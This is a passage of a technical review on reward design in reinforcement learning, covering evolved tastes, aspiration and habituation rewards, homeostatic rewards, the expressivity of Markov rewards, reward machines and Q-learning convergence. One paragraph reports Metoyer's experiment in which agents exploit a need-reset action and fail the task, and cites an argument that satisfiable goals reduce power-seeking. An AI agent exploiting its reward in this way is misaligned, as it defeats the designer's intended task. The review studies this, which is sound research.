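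The Boxes experiment supports the computational part of this claim, because neither the search nor the Q-learner distinguished between the values for eating and for opening boxes. The psychological distinction may still be useful, since rewards for novelty or surprise depend on the agent's history, while a reward for food depends more directly on the world. Singh and colleagues reply that hunger is also internal to the animal. They suggest that intrinsic rewards often depend on internal states because an animal's body and mind vary less between environments than its surroundings do.

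### Are evolved tastes a good model for designers?

The evolutionary models explain why a taste for something other than offspring can help, but they don't show that any particular human or animal taste is the best possible. Samuelson and Swinkels note that evolution finds solutions that are hard to improve on but not necessarily perfect. Their model has one number to adjust and no local optima where selection could get stuck. Real tastes have many interacting parts, so selection on them may get stuck. Singh and colleagues likewise say that their argument needs only rewards that are better than others.

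The order in which traits evolve can matter too. Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, simulated a population that inherits both tastes and estimates of how likely each action is to succeed. They accept that tastes fill gaps in prediction, but reject the conclusion that tastes are unrelated to how much an action contributes to fitness. When tastes evolved before prediction, they always ended up positively correlated with an action's contribution to fitness, and the later evolution of prediction did not undo this. When only tastes evolved, the correlation was positive, negative or close to zero, depending on the errors in prediction, and only about 0.01 in either direction.

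Korb and Brumley attribute the view they reject to Samuelson and Swinkels, but this attribution seems too strong. Samuelson and Swinkels say that a taste doesn't measure an action's value, but they also expect tastes for actions with a high average value to tend to be strong. In the example above, raising the constant from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the best y.

Researchers also risk inventing a past to fit whatever tastes people have now. Robson calls for general and complete models partly to avoid such "just-so" stories. Vromen argues in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson's own scenarios leave out relevant ideas from other evolutionary work, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

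Even a taste that was once close to optimal may not suit present conditions. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of putting on 20 pounds of fat before winter, and Rayo and Robson mention contraception, which breaks the old link between sex and offspring. Other inherited tastes may still contain useful information. Pregnant women develop a distaste for some foods with toxins that can reach the fetus, and did so long before anyone knew about the toxins.

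Unlike evolution in these models, human designers can often give the agent a missing fact directly. In the example where rejecting always succeeds a third of the time, a programmer could write that number into the agent's model and leave y at 0. The agent would then succeed 55.6% of the time. But if the programmer added the fact and kept the old taste of 1/3, the agent would always accept and its success rate would fall to 50%, below the 52.5% it achieved with the taste and the useless signal.

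## Can comparison and habituation improve a reward?

The tastes in these evolutionary models stay fixed for life, but people's satisfaction changes as they get used to a higher salary and compare it with what their colleagues earn. Some economists explain both tendencies as ways to make the best use of a limited capacity for pleasure. If they are right, an artificial agent might also learn better from a reward that changes with its expectations.

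### A limited scale

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a measuring instrument that an animal uses to rank its options. Happiness can only range from 0 to 1, and the animal can't rank two options if their expected happiness is too close. Either limit would be harmless without the other. If the range were unlimited, a steeper scale could magnify any difference until the animal noticed it. Any scale that assigned more happiness to better options would work if the animal could notice every difference.

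Suppose a forager notices differences of at least 0.05 and has to choose between two trees. One yields 63 fruits on average and the other 60, and actual harvests follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. In a bad year the averages fall to 33 and 30. The table gives the difference in expected happiness between the two trees:

| Happiness scale | Normal year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly from 0 to 100 fruits | 0.03 | 0.03 |
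| Jumps from 0 to 1 at 63 fruits | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| Jumps from 0 to 1 at 33 fruits | 0.002 | 0.12 |

The even scale never separates the trees clearly enough, whereas a jump does, but only if it lies near the harvests the forager is choosing between. The jump therefore has to move when conditions change. Rayo and Becker prove that as the smallest noticeable difference approaches zero, the best scale is a single jump at the average output of the best available action. A gentler slope is better if the forager knows more about current conditions than evolution can build into the scale.

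The benchmark at which the reward jumps should depend on what predicts the next harvest. If each harvest predicts the next well, the benchmark should be the previous harvest, and the animal gets used to whatever it has. If weather affects everyone alike, the benchmark should be the neighbours' average, because subtracting it removes the luck they share. When both apply, the benchmark should be the animal's last harvest plus the change in the neighbours' average. A neighbour's sudden success then hurts the animal only in the period when it happens.

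Robson and Robalino describe a simple way for a utility scale to adjust itself. Their agent perceives only which of several intervals an outcome falls in, and it guesses when two outcomes share an interval. With one threshold at the median outcome, it chooses wrongly 25% of the time. If outcomes improve until only a tenth of them fall below that threshold, the error rate rises to 41%. Under their adjustment rule, each outcome slightly narrows the interval it lands in, which moves the thresholds towards the common outcomes. In a simulation with nine thresholds, average utility jumped when outcomes permanently improved, then fell back to its old level.

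### Why not foresee the adjustment?

An animal that knows its benchmark will change might do less this year to make next year's target easier, or see no point in a success that it will soon take for granted. Robson and Samuelson (2011) analyse this problem in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, using a two-period model in which the first choice affects fitness in both periods.

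After the first period, the best scale for the second choice jumps at the total fitness the animal can now expect. A poor first choice lowers that benchmark. In the simplest case, an animal that then chooses well has an even chance of beating the benchmark, regardless of its first choice. If it foresaw this, it would have no reason to make a good first choice.

Robson and Samuelson's solution is to separate the utility that guides a choice from the utility the animal feels later. When making the first choice, the animal uses a scale with a fixed benchmark and doesn't anticipate that the benchmark will later change. The model would explain why people expect to be much happier in California, although Californians are no happier than anyone else.

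In one of their examples, an investment x between 0 and 1 lowers present fitness by x² and raises later fitness by 2x. Present fitness also carries over into the next period, and if it carries over in full, total fitness is 2x − 2x². An animal that doesn't foresee its benchmark adjusting invests 0.5 and gains 0.5. An animal that does foresee it ignores the present loss, because the benchmark will adjust to offset it, so it invests 1 and gains nothing.

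Some psychologists advise people to choose by how they will actually feel. Robson and Samuelson reply that following this advice could only lower fitness, though they see no moral reason to maximise fitness. For a designer, this suggests that an agent whose reward shifts may do better if it plans as though the reward were fixed, as the bird with the recency bonus already does.

### Adding expectations and aspirations

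Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, applied the optimal reward problem to these habits. They gave a Q-learner the reward

w₁ r + w₂ [r − Q(s, a)] + w₃ (r − ρ)

where r is the designer's reward. The second term subtracts the agent's current estimate of the action's value, which stands for habituation. The third subtracts a fixed aspiration level ρ, which stands for comparison with a standard.

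The agent lives in a walled grid and gets 1 for each step on the food square. Poison squares cost 1, and sinkholes hold the agent in place 95% of the time. One move in ten goes astray. Dubey and colleagues tried every weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which makes 1,330 combinations, along with a range of aspiration levels. They also tuned the learning rate and exploration rate for each reward. The scores are total designer's reward per life, averaged over 100 versions of each world:

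| World | Designer's reward | Expectation only | Comparison only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| 7×7, each meal moves the agent to a random square | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7×7, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 13×13, each meal moves the agent to a random square | below 103 | below 103 | 103 | 130 |

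Comparison helped in every world. An agent with the designer's reward gets 0 on every empty square, so until it finds food it has no reason to prefer new squares to old ones. With an aspiration level of 0.9, each visit to an empty square lowers that square's value, and the agent moves on to squares it hasn't tried.

Adding expectation to comparison clearly helped in the large grid, where food is sparse. The evidence is weaker when the food moves. The lead of 177 is only about twice its standard error, and Dubey and colleagues chose the best of many rewards using the same 100 worlds from which they computed the scores.

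### What the extra terms do to a Q-learner

Used alone, the comparison term is the designer's reward minus a constant, the aspiration level ρ, multiplied by a weight. The weight makes no difference to a Q-learner with a fixed learning rate and a table that starts at zero. By Wiewiora's result, subtracting ρ at every step has the same effect as starting every entry at ρ/(1 − γ). With the tuned ρ of 0.9 and γ = 0.99, that starting value is 90. This is close to the true value of the starting square, which is about 0.99¹² × 100, or 89, because the best route to the food takes about 12 steps.

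Dubey and colleagues report that comparison cannot be reduced to optimistic starting values. But when the aspiration level ρ is fixed, comparison is exactly equivalent to using a starting value of ρ/(1 − γ).

The expectation term also has a familiar counterpart. With that term alone, the error in the Q-learning update is

w₂ (r − Q) + γ max Q′ − Q = (1 + w₂) [ w₂ r/(1 + w₂) + γ max Q′/(1 + w₂) − Q ]

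This is an ordinary Q-learner with a higher learning rate and a smaller discount factor, γ/(1 + w₂). When the food moves and expectation is used alone, the best weight is w₂ = 0.9, which lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.52.

A smaller discount factor helps the agent abandon a square that no longer has food. While the agent stays there, each update moves its estimated value of staying toward a discounted copy of that same estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate loses only 0.1% per step and takes about 700 steps to halve. Adding the expectation term with w₂ = 0.9 cuts the halving time to about seven steps.

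The case for a special reward is weaker because the extra terms in effect adjust two settings that Dubey and colleagues did not tune in the conventional agent. They tuned its learning and exploration rates, but kept its discount factor at 0.99 and its starting values at zero. Their experiments show that a reward can make up for poor settings, but not that it beats a conventional agent with all its settings tuned.

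### When aspirations fail

An aspiration level of −0.1 is too low, because the agent gets a reward of 0.1 for standing on any empty square and will probably never look for food. If the level is too high, every visited square looks bad, and the agent can even learn to avoid food. Dubey and colleagues saw this in a simplified large grid where each meal sent the agent back to the start. The low values of the starting squares lowered the value of eating. One agent took three steps instead of one to reach food on the next square.

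Lowering the aspiration level by a tenth halfway through life raised the average score in this world from 132 to 145, the same as adding the expectation term. A changing level adds something to the agent that no set of starting values can reproduce.

To study changing levels, Dubey and colleagues used a simpler task in which the agent repeatedly picks one of ten options with random payoffs. These are the average totals after 5,000 picks:

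| Options | Designer's reward | Fixed aspiration | Changing aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly different on average | 4,384 | 4,649 | 4,796 |
| Nearly alike | 4,792 | 4,786 | 4,791 |
| Payoffs drift after every pick | 32,220 | 30,880 | 34,609 |

Comparison did not help when the options were nearly alike. When payoffs drifted, a fixed comparison level hurt performance, while one that rose by 0.005 with each choice kept the agent searching. When the options were clearly different, UCB, a standard exploration rule, scored 4,876, which was better than any of these rewards.

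The best schedule differed between settings, and the designer had to search for it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) automates part of this. The designer sets one target for the total return, which still requires knowing what total is realistic. The agent then derives an aspiration level for each state by averaging that target with its best current estimate for that state.

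An agent that could set its own standards might lower them. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposes that an agent choose goals by expected prediction error, the return it would actually get minus the return it already expects. The agent gains nothing by pretending that everything is rewarding, because its expectation rises too. But it also has no reason to return to a place it already knows is good, so Gershman also considers a weighted mix of prediction error and ordinary value.

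### Are the better agents less happy?

Dubey and colleagues use the agent's reward at each step as a simple measure of its happiness. By this measure, the most successful agents are usually somewhat unhappy. In the drifting task, the agent with rising aspirations collects more and more while its own reward keeps falling. When the options are nearly identical, comparison makes the agent unhappy without any benefit, which Dubey and colleagues liken to the "paradox of choice".

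The measure has some support from a gambling study, cited by Gershman, in which recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people said they were. But the trade-off between happiness and success depends on how the designer writes the reward. A learner with an aspiration level of 0.9 behaves exactly like one that gets the plain reward and starts with every value at 90, yet the first counts as miserable on every empty square and the second as neutral. The simulations therefore can't show that success requires unhappiness, even in these agents. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very simple and blurs the distinction between wanting something and liking it.

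### Rewards for staying near a set point

Hunger fades when an animal has eaten enough, whereas an aspiration level can rise forever. A homeostatic reward copies hunger by paying the agent for bringing internal variables, such as energy or water, closer to a set point. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) writes it as

rₜ₊₁ = β (Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

where the drive D measures the distance from the set point and β sets the scale. If D is the square of hunger, cutting hunger from 0.8 to 0.6 earns 0.28, and cutting it from 0.3 to 0.1 earns only 0.08. The same meal is worth more to a hungrier agent. The reward is Markov if the agent's state includes its hunger. Otherwise it depends on history.

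The homeostatic reward is almost potential-based shaping. With β = 1 and −D as the potential, the shaping reward would be Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁. The homeostatic reward is lower by (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁, a small penalty for whatever drive remains. The shaping part cancels over time, so the penalty determines the best policy. Maximising the homeostatic reward is therefore equivalent to minimising the discounted deviation from the set point, as *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out.

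The forum post *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* argues that goals an agent can satisfy are likely to be safer than goals it maximises without limit, because the agent has less reason to seek power. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested the narrower question of whether limiting a reward stops an agent from exploiting it. The agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it also got a homeostatic reward for relieving three artificial needs. The homeostatic reward could total at most 0.75, the agent's starting drive, however long the episode lasted. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs at once.

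Agents without the reset action learned the task in 71 of 80 runs, and agents with it in only 2 of 80. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn more than 0.75 by finishing the task. The best policy under this reward would use the reset once or twice and still reach the goal, but PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, failed to find it.

A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored the task in every run. But the experiments give little reason to add such needs, because the homeostatic reward did not improve exploration once Metoyer controlled for the built-in rewards for picking up keys and opening doors.

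## Which goals can a Markov reward express?

As Metoyer's experiment showed, a reward can state a goal correctly and still be of little use to a particular agent. For some goals, though, no Markov reward ranks the right behaviour highest, however capable the agent is. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) separate these issues by treating reward as a language and distinguishing what it can express from how easy it is to compute with. Markov rewards are easy to compute with because standard planning and learning algorithms are built around them.

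### Three ways to state a task

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies what rewards can express, leaving aside how agents learn from them. In its setup, a designer, Alice, knows the environment and writes a Markov reward for an agent, Bob. The test is whether the returns from the starting state are in the order Alice wants.

Alice can state her task as a set of acceptable policies. The reward must then give all of them the highest possible return and every other policy a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may earn different returns as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. Alice can also rank policies, for instance as excellent, tolerable and dangerous, and leave some pairs unranked. Or she can rank trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. This can express a task such as "reach the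 goal safely within 30 steps, or at least get halfway within 20".

For each of these kinds of task, Abel and colleagues proved that there are examples no Markov reward can capture.

### Two rooms and two buttons

Their main example has two states and two actions. A robot moves back and forth between a left and a right room, and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants it to press a different colour in each room, but doesn't mind which colour goes with which room. The acceptable policies are therefore red-blue and blue-red, and the unacceptable ones are red-red and blue-blue.

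A Markov reward assigns one number to each colour in each room. If the robot starts on the left, a policy's return is its left-room reward plus γ times its right-room reward, all multiplied by 1/(1 − γ²). It follows that

V(red-blue) + V(blue-red) = V(red-red) + V(blue-blue)

because each of the four rewards appears once on either side. If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger. So no choice of numbers works, even under the looser version of the task.

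The designer could still get acceptable behaviour by rewarding only red on the left and blue on the right, but can't leave the choice between red-blue and blue-red to the robot. Similarly, no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on an open grid, because any of the four directions would do, but the right move in one square depends on the moves in the others.

The proof behind these examples shows that a Markov reward can express a set of acceptable policies only if you can get from any policy in the set to any other by changing one action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. Red-blue and blue-red fail this test because changing one action in either gives a policy that uses the same colour twice.

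Abel and colleagues estimated how common such tasks are by sampling random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets don't resemble the goals people usually have, so these shares are weak evidence of how often designers will run into the problem. Not every finite environment has an inexpressible task, although Abel and Ho restate the theorem as if it did. With a single state and two actions, the designer can accept either action alone or both, and a Markov reward can express all three options.

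### Computing the reward

When a suitable reward exists, an algorithm can find it. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's return is then

V = Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a), over all states and actions

which is linear in the unknown rewards. Each requirement, such as "this policy must beat that one", becomes a linear inequality. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, looks for the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin. If the best margin is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task. For a set of acceptable policies, it is enough to compare them with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them by a single action.

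The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of its input, but the input includes the task, and an environment with ten states and four actions has more than a million deterministic policies to rank. The designer also has to know the transition probabilities.

Abel and colleagues tried a reward built this way on a small grid with a goal, a fire and slippery floors. The two acceptable policies kept well away from the fire. Q-learning soon found one of them with the constructed reward, which is unsurprising because that reward was computed from those two policies. The usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour.

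Restricting the reward to a fixed list of values makes the problem much harder. Abel and colleagues proved that deciding whether a reward of only 0s and 1s can produce a given ranking of policies is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

### One task in several environments

A designer may also want one reward that works in several environments. The linear program can handle this by combining the inequalities from all of them, but the combined program may have no solution even if each environment's own program has one.

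For example, suppose red is now correct in both rooms, and the designer considers always pressing the wrong button on the left exactly as bad as always doing so on the right. Let γ be 0.9, and let the reward depend on the room and the colour. If the robot alternates between the rooms, starting on the left, each visit to the right room comes one step later, so the penalty for a mistake on the left must be 0.9 times the penalty for one on the right. If the robot instead visits the left room once and then stays on the right forever, the single mistake on the left must count as much as an endless series on the right, so its penalty must be 9 times that of each mistake on the right. The designer can therefore find a suitable reward for either environment, but not one that works in both.

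Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know exactly which environment Bob will face. That holds for tasks like this one, but not for all tasks. If Alice only wanted red in both rooms, a reward of 1 for red would work in either environment.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. They describe a goal as a designer's preference between probability distributions over finite histories. One policy is better than another if, from some time onward, the designer always prefers the histories it produces.

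Four of their five conditions come from the classical theory of expected utility:

- **Completeness:** for any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** a designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
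- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four guarantee a utility function u whose expected value matches the preferences. A history-based reward then follows at once. If h is the history so far and t is the next observation and action, the reward is

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

and the rewards along any history add up to its utility. In general, however, computing this reward requires a complete memory of the past.

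A fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, makes the reward Markov. It concerns what happens when the same experience t is placed before two possible continuations, A and B:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

The earlier experience may shrink the difference between the continuations, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but it can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there is a Markov reward r(t), with a discount factor that may depend on t, such that

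u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

A formal version of the proof exists in the proof-checking language Lean.

The two-button task breaks the fifth condition. The designer prefers blue on the right after red on the left, and red on the right after blue on the left. The earlier press therefore reverses the preference, and no factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference.

Bowling and colleagues also cover a designer who sees more than the agent, such as one who sees the hidden states of a POMDP. If this designer's preferences over sequences of hidden states and actions meet the five conditions, a reward that is Markov in those states can express them. For example, a designer who watches the whole grid could reward the bird for each step towards a worm it can't see. The bird can't compute this reward from its current observation, so someone would have to deliver it while the bird is acting.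 This reward wouldn't help a bird that has to work out the rewards of imagined steps by itself.

### Should goals meet these conditions?

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) accept the theorem but question whether every reasonable goal satisfies its conditions. The completeness condition rules out values that can't be compared with each other, and some philosophers believe happiness and justice are such values. The independence condition rules out some attitudes to risk. They recommend that researchers keep using rewards but stay open to other ways of describing goals, such as constraints and logical formulas.

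To illustrate the objection about risk, suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 on a fair coin toss, then chooses whether to receive a further 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first result always gives a total of 1, with no variance. A designer who subtracts more than twice the variance from the mean prefers the second policy, which depends on the first result. Bowling and colleagues point out that adding the first result to the state solves this example. The agent can then be rewarded for the right choice, but a variance penalty still violates independence, so in general it can't be expressed as an expected sum of rewards, even with memory.

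### A two-step errand

A history-based reward rarely has to depend on the whole history. In the button task, the agent can be rewarded using only the last colour pressed, with 1 for pressing the other colour and 0 for repeating it. A reward machine generalises this idea using a small finite-state automaton that changes state when certain events occur and gives a reward for each change.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari et al., 2026) illustrates this with an errand on a 12-by-9 grid. The agent gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and then going to the office. Its position alone doesn't determine the reward, because arriving at the office without coffee earns nothing. The machine starts in a state that means "no coffee yet". It moves to "has coffee" when the agent reaches the coffee machine, and from there to "done", with a reward of 1, when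 the agent reaches the office.

Suppose the agent is one square east of the coffee machine and two squares north of the office. Without coffee, it needs four moves: west, east, south and south. It passes through its starting square twice, and has to go west the first time and south the second. With γ = 0.9, and no other coffee machine nearby, the Q-values in that square are:

| Machine state | Go west | Go south |
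|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Has coffee | 0.73 | 0.90 |

A table based on position alone has only one value for each action in this square, so it can't rank the actions correctly both times. Position and machine state together are Markov, and ordinary Q-learning works on the pair. Including the machine state doubles the number of situations from 108 to 216, not counting the finished errand.

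An agent can also learn the machine. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) uses a treasure hunt in which the same event brings different rewards depending on what came before. An agent gets 10 for finding a map, then 70 for hiring a guide, 95 for collecting the treasure and 180 for selling it. If it goes from the map straight to the jeweller and then to the treasure, it gets 10, 0 and 0. The learning algorithm chooses sequences of events to test, and the agent acts out each one to find what rewards it brings. The number of sequences to test grows only polynomially with the size of the machine, but chance can spoil an attempt, so testing one sequence may take many tries. The method also assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities and can start again at any time.

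### Reward machines as memory

Remembering progress on a task is different from remembering hidden facts about the world. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie et al., 2021) shows the difference with a simulated world of three rooms joined by a hallway. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in one of the other two, and the agent sees only the room it is in. It gets a reward of 1 for eating a cookie.

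This reward is already Markov, and a machine with a single state reproduces it perfectly. But that machine doesn't help the agent, because it doesn't record where the cookie might be. A machine with four states does: no cookie, cookie in either room, cookie in the green room, and cookie in the blue room. The agent needs the extra states to pursue the goal, even though the reward can be expressed without them.

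Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine perfect if its state and the current observation predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does. The best policy for a perfect machine is also the best policy for the POMDP. Such a machine exists whenever the agent can reach only a finite number of belief states. For example, after its first meal, the bird with the hidden worm either knows which corridor holds the worm or has narrowed it down to two, so six machine states are enough.

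To learn a machine, the agent first moves at random for 200,000 steps. A search program then looks for the machine with at most ten states that best narrows down which events can follow which. If the agent later sees something the machine had ruled out, the program searches again. Whenever the program finds a better machine, the agent relearns its policy from scratch.

Agents with learned reward machines reached the optimal policy in the cookie world and came close to it in a symbol-matching world. Agents with recurrent neural networks made little progress, even though Toro Icarte and colleagues plotted these agents' best runs against the median run with a learned machine. All the agents received the same event detectors, such as one for seeing a cookie, but people had chosen the events with the tasks in mind. The search can also miss hidden facts that change only how likely events are. If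 a button turns off a wind that usually blows the agent back, the same events are possible whether the wind is on or off, so nothing in the search favours recording the wind's state.

### Noisy events and learned rewards

Real detectors make mistakes, and a single false "coffee" signal can put the machine in the wrong state. Parac and colleagues therefore have the agent keep a probability for each machine state, so an agent that is 80% sure it has the coffee can allow for the chance that it doesn't. Their method also uses these probabilities to decide when to learn a new machine and to give extra shaping rewards for likely progress. In their tests, the agent did about as well as agents with handwritten machines and better than a recurrent network. Its belief covers only the machine's few states, so it is much smaller than a belief over every hidden state of the world.

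The reward may also be noisy. Ordinary reward machines assign a fixed number to each transition, so they can't represent a reward that varies randomly. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) instead assigns each transition a probability distribution over rewards.

A designer may know the right order of steps without knowing how many points each should earn. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses an automaton only to rank trajectories, mainly by the number of steps completed in the right order and then by the distance to the next one. For example, an agent that has the coffee but is still far from the office ranks above one that is about to reach the coffee machine. A learning algorithm then fits a reward to these rankings as a function of the environment's state, the automaton's state and the action. On six simulated tasks, this often worked better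 than using the automaton to set the rewards directly.

Alinejad and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy is close to optimal, but their proof assumes that the learned returns are numerically close to the true ones on most trajectories. Rankings don't ensure this, because returns of 1, 2 and 3 give the same ranking as 1, 2 and 100. The difference matters when the agent has to weigh a risk.

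### What does the memory cost?

Most bounded agents cannot use an unrestricted history-based reward. With the bird's 15 observations and five actions, ten steps can produce up to 75¹⁰ histories, or more than five billion billion. A learner that treated each history as a separate state would almost never see the same one twice. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) criticises an earlier kind of machine on related grounds: its rules could refer to the whole trajectory, which made them needlessly complicated and, in principle, made the machine redundant.

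A small machine avoids this growth, but finding one takes data and computation. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports tests on a 25-by-25 grid. From 1,000 recorded trajectories, the full method took about seven minutes to find a seven-state machine for the hidden state and a separate two-state machine for the reward. Without a step that supplements the observations, the search took seven and a half hours and the reward machine grew to 218 states. Even with ten times as much data, the reward machine found without that step had 15 states.

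Even with the right machine, learning can be slow if the reward comes only at the end. Malegaonkar and colleagues distinguish tasks by whether the reward gives feedback on the steps that move the machine forward. In the errand, fetching the coffee earns nothing until the agent reaches the office. A reward for fetching the coffee would help a slow learner, but if the agent can earn it repeatedly, it may never deliver any coffee. Potential-based shaping on the machine's state avoids this risk.

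An agent without enough memory to track the reward machine's state gains little from a reward that depends on it. The agent receives a reward of 1 on some visits to the office and 0 on others, and it can't tell why. If the designer can't give it more memory, a Markov reward for a simpler task may work better, such as fetching the coffee and leaving the delivery to someone else.

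## What can be proved about learning when observations are not Markov?

Like an agent that can't track its reward machine, any agent with an incomplete agent state treats some different situations as the same. Q-learning that treats this state as complete still converges under fairly mild conditions, but the values it learns can favour the wrong action. A different reward can sometimes correct this.

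### Choosing what the agent remembers

An agent computes its new agent state from the old one, its latest action and the observation that followed:

S′ = f(S, a, o)

The designer chooses f. For example, designers of Atari-playing agents often keep the last four video frames because, as Tao and colleagues note, a single frame leaves out part of the game's state.

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, build an agent from only a starting agent state, the rule f and a reward function r(S, a, o). The agent computes its own reward from what it remembers and observes, so the choice of f also limits what the reward can depend on. If f doesn't record how long a customer has waited, for example, r can't penalise long waits. Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, also treat f as a design choice. They let the reward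 depend on the agent state partly so that a designer can penalise the agent for the computation it uses.

### A machine with a hidden temperature

A small example shows how f and r can make up for each other. An agent controls a machine that is either warm or cold, but it has no thermometer. At each step it can run the machine or let it rest:

| Action | Machine is warm | Machine is cold |
|---|---|---|
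| Run | Earns 1, stays warm | Earns −1, becomes warm |
| Rest | Earns 0.2, becomes cold | Earns 0.2, stays cold |

The best policy is to run the machine all the time. This loses 1 at most once and then earns 1 at every step.

Suppose that the agent has no memory, so its table has one entry for running and one for resting. It explores by choosing between them with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.9. The machine is then warm half the time, so running earns 0 on average and resting earns 0.2. With a suitably shrinking learning rate, the table converges to

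Q(rest) = 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2 and Q(run) = 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

When the agent stops exploring, it rests forever and earns 0.2 per step, for a return of 2. Running forever would return 8 from a cold start and 10 from a warm one. More experience wouldn't help, because the table already holds the correct averages.

The averages depend on how the agent explores. If it runs the machine with probability p, the machine is warm for a share p of the time, and running earns 2p − 1 on average. That beats resting only if p is above 0.6. For example, running earns 0.9 on average if the agent runs the machine 95% of the time, but −0.9 if it runs it 5% of the time. An agent that mostly follows its current estimates can therefore get stuck either mostly running the machine or mostly resting.

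The designer can solve the problem by changing f so that the agent remembers its last action. That action reveals the temperature, and Q-learning then finds the best policy with the designer's reward.

The designer can also leave the agent without memory and add a bonus for running, but this requires already knowing that the agent should run. A bonus of 0.3 is enough if the agent explores evenly, and any bonus above 1.2 is enough however it explores.

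Potential-based shaping on observations has no effect here, because every observation is the same, so both actions get the same extra reward. A potential on histories does work because, as with the foraging bird, the reward then depends on past actions that the agent has no record of. Setting Φ to 2 after running and 0 after resting matches the difference in value between a warm and a cold machine. Running then earns 0.8 on average and resting earns 0.2 − 2p, so running is better for every p.

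### When does Q-learning settle?

Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, prove that this kind of convergence is general. The agent has to keep trying every action in every agent state. For each such pair, the average reward and the frequencies of the next agent states also have to settle in the long run. The table then converges to the solution of

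Q(S, a) = r̄(S, a) + γ Σ q(S′ | S, a) maxₐ′ Q(S′, a′), summed over S′

where r̄ is the average reward and q gives the long-run frequencies. These are the optimal Q-values of an imaginary MDP whose states are the agent states.

The theorem allows history-based rewards if their averages converge. But the limit depends on the reward only through these averages, r̄, so a history-based reward can help this kind of learner only by changing them, as the shaping reward did. The recency bonus could do more for the foraging bird because the bird used it to plan.

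*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a stricter condition as necessary and sufficient for Q-learning to converge. Under this condition, all histories that share an agent state have the same optimal Q-values. The machine's table converges even though the machine violates this condition, so the condition makes more sense as a requirement for converging to the right values.

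*Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) extends the convergence result to agents that get an extra reward for acting unpredictably, a common way to encourage exploration. In 25 runs of 100,000 steps on a problem with four hidden states and two observations, the table converged to the predicted values, which depended on how the agent explored.

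With the extra reward, the agent learns to choose partly at random. This can help an agent that has to turn left in one room and right in another that looks the same, because any fixed choice would leave it stuck in one of them. It would hurt in the machine example, where, with uniform exploration and the weight that Sinha and colleagues used, the agent would learn to run the machine 45% of the time and earn about 0.065 per step instead of 0.2. Sinha and colleagues don't guarantee that the agent finds the best policy its agent state allows.

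These results apply to learning with tables, but large problems need approximations such as neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) studies one of the simplest approximations, a weighted sum of chosen features. Estimates of a fixed policy's value still converge under similar conditions. Q-learning may not converge, even in ordinary MDPs. One exception is when the features only sort situations into bins, which turns the method back into a table.

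### How wrong can the values be?

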